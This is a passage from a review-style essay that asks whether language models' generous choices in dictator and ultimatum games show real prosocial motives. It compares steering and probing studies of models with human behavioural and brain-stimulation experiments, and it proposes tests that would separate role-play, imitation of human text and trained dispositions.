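Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried to change the effect of one characteristic at a time. Llama-3.1-8B played male and female characters aged 20 to 60 who could give up to $20. In some trials they could also take money, and in some they would meet the recipient afterward. Ma kept the 571 of 1,000 trials in which the model correctly calculated both players' final amounts. The model gave nothing in 35% of these and half in the other 65%. It was more likely to give when it couldn't take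 money and when it would meet the recipient.

Ma then found the direction that separates female from male characters, removed its overlap with the other characteristics, and kept only the part that pointed along the difference between giving $10 and giving nothing. Ma added this part at each combination of 31 layers and 61 strengths, for 1,891 versions of the experiment. In 320 of them, female characters were significantly more or less likely to give than male ones. They were more likely to give in 315 of the 320, even though many of these versions steered away from "female", and the strength of steering barely correlated with the size of the difference.

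Ma concludes that steering can substantially change how gender affects giving, but these results are close to what we would expect if steering had no effect on the gender gap. Before any steering, female characters were slightly more likely to give, though not significantly so. If that gap were real and steering never changed it, random variation would make it significant in about a fifth of the versions, nearly always in favor of women, and the observed share was 17%. The method also adds the same push for male and female characters, so it should have a larger effect on how often they give overall than on the gap between them.

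Even when steering clearly works, we can't tell from its effect what the direction represents. In the example with two activations, suppose the later layers ignore the second number. The directions (2, −3) and (2, 100) would then have the same effect on the answer, so we couldn't tell which one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small pushes. They also tested it with traits such as politeness and truthfulness in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding random directions at right angles to the original changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. In one case, two largely opposite directions produced similar scores, although this could also happen if neither had much effect.

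### The same choices from different processes

A model may contain information without using it. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested for this in four models by tracing one quantity from the prompt to the choice. The quantity was how strongly a player's own payoffs favor one action if the other player chooses at random. The models played all 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. These include the prisoner's dilemma and coordination games but no fairness games, so nobody divides a sum of money.

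Two of the models, the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-72B, made the same choice in 555 of 576 trials (96.4%). A probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, was about equally good in both at identifying which action the payoffs favored.

Ferraz and colleagues then tested whether each model's choices followed this internal signal. In some games the signal is stronger than the payoffs warrant, so a model that uses it should choose the recommended action more often in those games. In the assistant, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with a 4.7-point increase in choosing that action, after adjusting for the actual payoffs. In the base model, the change was −1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. At least in this pair, post-training seems to have changed how the incentive affected the choice while leaving nearly all the choices the same.

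In all nine tested games where one action pays more whatever the other player does, artificially strengthening the signal shifted both models' preferences toward that action. The signal could therefore affect the base model's decision even though it had little detectable influence in ordinary play.

Steering experiments show that changing a model's activations along certain directions can change how much it gives, but they don't show that the model uses those directions when nobody intervenes. For example, the altruism feature that Fan and colleagues boosted was not among the ten most active features when the model played without steering.

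Ferraz and colleagues also told the models to follow particular preferences. Telling them to avoid inequality changed their choice rates by 64 percentage points on average in the 17 games that could test it, while telling them to maximize their own payoff changed the rates by only 9 points in 96 games. So by default these models played roughly as self-interested players would, unlike the many models that give half as dictators. The games used neutral option letters and no language about giving, which may partly explain the difference.

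A comparable experiment using the dictator game would vary how much each dollar given is worth to the recipient and measure how strongly the model's activations represent the recipient's gain. If the model uses this representation, it should give more when the representation is stronger than the payoffs warrant and less when it is weaker.

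## Do generous choices show that a player cares about the other?

Researchers disagree about what generous choices in these games show, even when the players are people. Stanley and colleagues point out that the same choice can come from generosity, guilt or indifference, so a single choice rarely identifies a motive. Economists have therefore tested whether people keep giving when the dictator game is changed in ways that should not matter to someone who cares about the recipient.

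### When people stop giving

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) let dictators take money as well as give it. Both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5. In the ordinary version, the dictator could give away any part of the extra $5. In the second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient, and in the third, up to $5. In the fourth, the dictator could again take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by spending half an hour on charity mail. Each version had between 24 and 50 dictators.

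| Version | Dictators who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Can only give | 71% | $1.33 |
| Can also take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Can also take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Can also take up to $5, money earned | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose a dictator who cares only about the final payoffs gives $1 in the ordinary version, keeping $9 and leaving the other player $6. That dictator prefers this division to keeping $10 and leaving $5. The same division is still available when taking is possible. Someone who finds $10 and $5 too unequal should not prefer $11 and $4, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula rules out that preference. The share of givers should therefore have stayed near 71%, but it fell by half when dictators could also take $1.

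List suggests that the available options change what seems acceptable. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, so a dictator who doesn't want to seem selfish has to give something. When the dictator can also take from the other player, giving nothing looks moderate. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found a similar reversal and went further, arguing that the data are better explained by treating gifts as an artefact of the experiment, since participants may give because the experimenter seems to expect it.

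When both players in List's experiment had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken $5 from a stranger. They passed up the money out of some kind of respect for the other player, even if they didn't want to make that player richer, so List's results don't show that people are simply selfish.

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found a smaller drop among Czech students, from 64% to 42%, which just missed statistical significance. On average, dictators said they thought the recipient expected to gain 25 units of experimental money when dictators could only give, but to lose 17 units when they could also take. This supports List's explanation.

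In another pair of versions, recipients chose whether to enter the game, and the share of givers fell only from 50% to 43% when taking became possible. Abraham and Krčál suggest that this game may measure altruism more reliably, but the evidence is weak. The drop was not significantly different from the one in the earlier pair, and the average transfer still went from 42 units given to 8 units taken.

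### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), tested whether people stay generous when they can avoid knowing the consequences of a choice. Dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. When dictators could see both players' payoffs, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they saw only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs had an even chance of being swapped, so that the $6 option gave the recipient $5 and the $5 option gave the recipient $1. Dictators could click a button to see the recipient's payoffs at no cost.

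*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without looking. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports that only 37% of dictators who faced the original payoffs chose the equal split.

A dictator who follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula should not behave this way. When the payoffs are visible, the equal split is worth 5 and the selfish option 6 − 5b, so a dictator who chooses the equal split must have a b (the dislike of being ahead) of at least 0.2. When the payoffs are hidden, a dictator who looks gets 5 from the equal split half the time and 6 − b the other half, which averages 5.5 − 0.5b. A dictator who takes the $6 without looking averages 6 − 3b. Looking is better whenever b is above 0.2, so nearly all of the roughly 74% of dictators who would choose the equal split when the payoffs are visible should click the button to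 see them, but only 56% of dictators did.

Dana and colleagues conclude that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. In 14 later studies that Grossman and Hua combined, 45% of 3,332 participants chose not to learn how their choice would affect the other player, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, found that people also choose more selfishly in a trust game when they have similar excuses. An online experiment on donations, *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, found no such effect.

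People may have other reasons for not looking. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, analyzed 33,603 decisions and attributed the avoidance mainly to selfishness, partly because people who don't look usually take the selfish option. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, object that this pattern proves little. A dictator who doesn't look has no reason to take $5 instead of $6, because the recipient has the same chance of getting $5 either way.

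Researchers tested other explanations by having people divide money between themselves and a charity, and between two charities. Hiding one side's payoffs shifted choices by 12.1 percentage points when the participant's own money was at stake and by 12.5 points when it wasn't. Some people may therefore avoid the information because they dislike difficult tradeoffs or aren't paying attention. Only 17% of participants gave generously with full information and chose selfishly when they could avoid it, while 61% were generous both times. These results suggest more generosity than the 2007 experiment did, although people may treat charities differently from strangers.

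### What supports a motive in people

Larson and Capra repeated the 2007 experiment with 54 students, half of them dictators. The dictators took cash from envelopes so that neither the recipients nor the experimenters would know who had chosen what. People who give only to impress others should stop giving under these conditions. When the payoffs were visible, 78% of dictators gave up a dollar so that a stranger would get $5 instead of $1, but only 22% of those facing the same trade-off did so when the payoffs were hidden.

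The 78% is evidence of a motive that doesn't depend on an audience, but giving cost only $1, and dictators could still have given to keep a good opinion of themselves. Some may also have doubted that they were anonymous, because the instructions asked them to state how much they had taken on a form and sign it with a student or Social Security number.

Researchers can use brain imaging to study what happens before the choice. Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned 19 responders as they answered offers to divide $10. The responders believed that some offers came from people they had just met and others from a computer, though the researchers had fixed them all in advance. Unfair offers from people produced more activity in the anterior insula than fair offers from people or the same unfair offers from a computer. Responders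 with a stronger insula response to unfair offers rejected more of them. A later study, *Money talks*, again found more insula activity for unfair offers and for human proposers.

The anterior insula also responds to pain, hunger and disgust, so its activity suggests a negative reaction without identifying which one. The reaction need not be a wish to punish. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports a similar response in a game where rejecting an offer did not reduce the proposer's money, although responders rejected less often in that game. Resentment at one's own treatment is also different from concern for someone else. An experiment described in *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies*, a 2026 review, comes closer to showing such concern, because the insula also responded to unfair offers made to a person the participant was playing for.

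Scans can't show whether this activity causes the choice. Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*. 52 people played as responders after receiving either a sham treatment or magnetic pulses that suppressed activity in the left or right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. The lowest possible offer was 4 Swiss francs out of 20. People accepted it 45% of the time after disruption on the right side, 15% after disruption on the left and 9% after the sham treatment. Yet all three groups rated the offer as equally unfair. The disruption made no significant difference when a computer had generated the offer.

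Knoch and colleagues conclude that people need this region to act on their sense of fairness when money tempts them. A follow-up, *Studying the Neurobiology of Social Interaction with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2007), found that a weak electric current reduced the punishment of unfair offers. Sanfey and colleagues had proposed instead that the region supports the goal of getting money and competes with the urge to reject. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* found that people with more self-control accept unequal splits more often, which fits Sanfey's proposal better than Knoch's. The stimulation experiments show that the region affects what people do about unfairness, but its exact role is unclear. Whatever that role is, a responder who rejects 4 francs costs the proposer 16, so rejection is not kind to the proposer.

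The most direct brain evidence on giving comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people value many things, including food and money. Messimeris and colleagues report that these patients give less to anonymous strangers, even to people who are suffering, and return less as trustees. Results from the ultimatum game conflict. Early studies found that the patients rejected more unfair offers than other people did, while a recent one found that they accepted more. The studies are also small.

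People therefore do seem to be motivated to give up money for others or for fairness, but much of their giving depends on whether the situation seems to call for it. Researchers learned this by making giving costly, private or avoidable, and by interfering with the brain. They could not have learned it from the average gift of 28% alone, and we cannot learn a model's motives just from its gift of 50%.

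### Five readings of the models' choices

Economists can avoid the question of motives by defining preferences by choices alone. A player has a preference if some consistent ranking of outcomes fits the player's choices. Suppose that a dictator has $6, the recipient gets triple the gift, and the dictator gives $1, which leaves the dictator with $5 and the recipient with $3. In another game, the same dictator has $12, the recipient gets half the gift, and the dictator gives $8, which leaves both with $4. In each game, the dictator could have chosen the other game's outcome and had money left over, so no consistent ranking in which more money is better fits both choices. James Andreoni and John Miller tested human dictators for this kind of consistency in *Giving According to GARP* (2002), and nearly all of them passed or came close.

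Mei and colleagues treated chatbots the same way when they estimated how much weight the models put on a partner's payoff. The best argument for this reading is that it applies the same standard to models that economists apply to people. List notes that the basic axioms of utility theory don't specify whether a player cares about anyone else's income. But a program that always gives half would pass the consistency test in the example, so this reading leaves open what produces the choices.

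Another reading is that the models reproduce human text, as Petr Parshakov suggested for the Russian dictator experiments. The strongest version doesn't require a model to remember any experiment, because it could have learned a general norm of sharing from other writing. The motives behind the generosity would then belong to the people who wrote the text.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer a third account in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that words such as "wants" and "believes" describe the character, not the program that produces it. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object usually hasn't settled on one, as a human player would have. If the user asks for the answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that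 also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, the program can continue a conversation as any of several characters, and each new word narrows the possibilities.

In the dictator game, generosity would be a trait of the helpful assistant the model plays, much as ruthlessness is a trait of the trader that GPT-3.5 plays when a prompt describes one. The generosity still matters, because a stranger who receives money from a role-playing chatbot gains as much as from any other giver. Shanahan and colleagues stress that a character's actions can have real effects if the program has the means to act.

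Others, including Li and Shirado, and Araujo and Uhlig, attribute the generosity to post-training. In the strongest form of this view, post-training not only selects a character but also changes the model's weights, so the tendency to be generous remains when the prompt assigns no role and can affect choices that the trainers never scored. If that tendency also responded to what happens to the other player, it would be a reasonable candidate for prosocial motivation.

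The view that a model has a generous disposition is hard to separate from the view that it is playing a role. If a model plays the same generous character whenever nobody tells it otherwise, that character amounts to a disposition. A defender of the role-play view can answer that one sentence in the prompt removes the character. But people also act differently as negotiators than as parents, and we don't conclude that they have no character of their own. The disagreement is partly about how much of a model's default behavior has to remain when its role changes for that behavior to count as a disposition.

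The remaining possibility is that the games measure nothing stable. Ma's inconsistent results across models and prompts suggest this, and *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* includes a similar judgment in its title. A preference should help predict what a player does in a new situation. If the currency unit or a round number affects the gift more than the payoffs do, an estimated dislike of inequality applies to little beyond the prompt used to estimate it.

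### Where the readings predict different results

If preferences are defined by choices, the only prediction is that a player's choices will be consistent. The other readings make more specific predictions about what should happen when a researcher changes the experiment.

| Change | Reproduces human text | Plays a character | Trained disposition | Nothing stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | The familiar answer persists | Choices change to suit the character | Choices change to serve the same aim | Choices change without a pattern |
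| New wording, same payoffs | Choices follow similar texts | Choices hold unless the wording suggests another character | Choices mostly hold | Choices shift for no good reason |
| New game | The usual human answer to that game | The same character's priorities | The same priorities | Little connection |
| New role in the prompt | Choices follow texts about that role | Choices change fully | Part of the default remains | Unpredictable |
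| Ordinary work instead of a game | Choices follow texts about that work | Choices depend on the role at work | The tendency carries over | Little connection |

When payoffs are changed, different models' choices support different explanations. When Dodivers and Rafai changed how much each dollar was worth to the recipient, ChatGPT-4o's giving was consistent with altruism. This is hard to explain by a memorized number, but either a disposition or a generous character would explain it. Qwen3-32B defected in the last round of a changed prisoner's dilemma even though it lost points by doing so, which suggests that it was reproducing human text. Its ultimatum threshold, which is near the human value, is weaker evidence for the same explanation. R1-Distill's choices are evidence against recitation, but they are also consistent with a selfish responder.

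Models took money less often than people did in the Russian experiments, but that doesn't show whether the option to take reduces a model's giving. The human experiments suggest testing this by comparing how much a model gives with and without that option. A model that reproduces human behavior should give less when it can also take money, while one with a fixed concern for the final payoffs should give the same amount in both cases, which would make it more consistent than List's participants.

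Researchers could also hide the recipient's payoffs and let the model request them. A model that copied the published results would choose without requesting them about 45% of the time, while one that gave weight to the recipient's payoff would request them whenever they could change its choice. Because assistants may request missing information out of habit, the test would need a control in which the hidden number doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

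Rewording gives some support to the view that the choices reflect nothing stable, but again not for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave very different amounts when the currency was called "Bitcoin" than when it was called "BTC", whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed near an equal split under every wording. Grossman and Hua report that small changes in wording also had large effects on whether people in pilot studies looked at the hidden payoffs, so instability alone can't rule out a motive. The type of change matters, though, because an option to take money alters what a gift means to both players, and an abbreviation doesn't. A stable gift doesn't prove a motive either, because a model that had memorized "half" as the answer would give just as consistently.

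A trained disposition to be generous explains the results least well when the same model plays several games. GPT-4 gave more as dictator than it offered as proposer, and Llama-3.1-8B gave more in an ordinary dictator game than it sent when the experimenter tripled the money. Neither pattern fits a steady concern for the other player, although differences in the instructions may explain part of both. GPT-4o gave half the money and demanded very little as responder, which fits better with a disposition to put others first, but the model could also have memorized both answers. Mistral 7B's very large offers are weak evidence of a disposition to help, because the model justified them as a way to avoid rejection.

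Assigning a model a new role changes its behavior greatly. GPT-3.5, for example, gave very different amounts when it played different characters. The role-play reading predicts this, but the other readings can also explain it, since texts about selfish people describe selfish acts. The evidence that part of a model's default behavior persists in a new role is weaker. Yadav and colleagues' "greedy" models compromised more than expected, but greedy people might do the same.

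Finding an internal cause of generous choices would help to distinguish a motive from a mere pattern of behavior. Steering can make a model more generous, but it may work much like an instruction in the prompt. The human evidence is more informative because Knoch and colleagues suppressed a process that the brain was already using, and the patients in Messimeris and colleagues' review had lost part of such a process. The equivalent test for a model would be to remove a feature and see whether the model gives less than it usually does. Ferraz and colleagues came closer to observing ordinary play by tracing how models use information about incentives. Their results support the idea that post-training changes how a model decides, but the information concerned the player's own payoffs, and none of the games involved sharing.

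The model has nothing to lose in any of these experiments, a limitation that most human experiments avoid. Knoch and colleagues could test the strength of a fairness motive because it competed with real money. When a model gives away $50, its choice shows which division it produces, but not whether concern for the recipient could outweigh anything else. The people who divided money between two charities were in much the same position, since their choices showed which division they favored but not what they would give up for it.

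Researchers could bring the choice closer to a real sacrifice by giving a model a limited number of steps to complete a task and letting it give some of them to another model that needs them. A model disposed to help should share steps even when this lowers its own chance of finishing. The test would still depend on how strongly the model pursues the task, so researchers would have to measure that first.

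Conduct outside games is the least studied of these tests. List asks why students who send cash to anonymous strangers in a laboratory rarely do so anywhere else, and the same question applies to models. In Cook and colleagues' currency trade, the Llama 4 models refused to give anything, which counts against a general tendency to give unless they treated the trade as ordinary business. Sun and Zhang found that steering Qwen 2.5-7B based on written answers to moral dilemmas raised its gifts in games, so in that model at least, the difference between helpful and selfish answers has something in common with the difference between large and small gifts. Neither experiment shows whether a model that shares imaginary money would also share something useful while working.

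### People learn fairness too

A model that learned to share from human text could still have a prosocial motive. People also learn fairness from others, and we still regard it as their own. Offers and rejections differed between the 15 small-scale societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, which would be surprising if everyone were born with the same rule. Knoch and colleagues describe fairness goals as dependent on culture. *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Brüne, Scheele and colleagues, 2012) describes one leading account, in which the right prefrontal cortex controls selfish motives through norms that people acquire from their culture.

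What someone has learned matters more than where they learned it. Suppose two children are taught by their parents to share. One learns to give half without thinking about the recipient, while the other comes to want the recipient to have something. They behave the same way when dividing ten sweets, but differently when a gift would triple in value or when they could avoid finding out what the recipient gets. The same tests apply to a model, whether it learned from stories, published experiments or human ratings.

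This answer rebuts an argument that models lack motives, but it does not show that they have them. A critic can still say that human learning builds on something models lack. Children have needs and feelings before they learn any rule, they lose something when they share, and unfair offers activate a brain region that also responds to pain. This objection is stronger because it concerns what the learner is like, not just where the rule came from.

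How strongly generous choices suggest that a player cares about the other depends on what caring requires. If it requires only a prosocial motive, meaning an inner state that makes a player act for another's good, a model could in principle care without feeling anything, and researchers could look for that state by removing some of the model's internal features. If caring also requires feeling, no pattern of choices in these games would be enough to show it.
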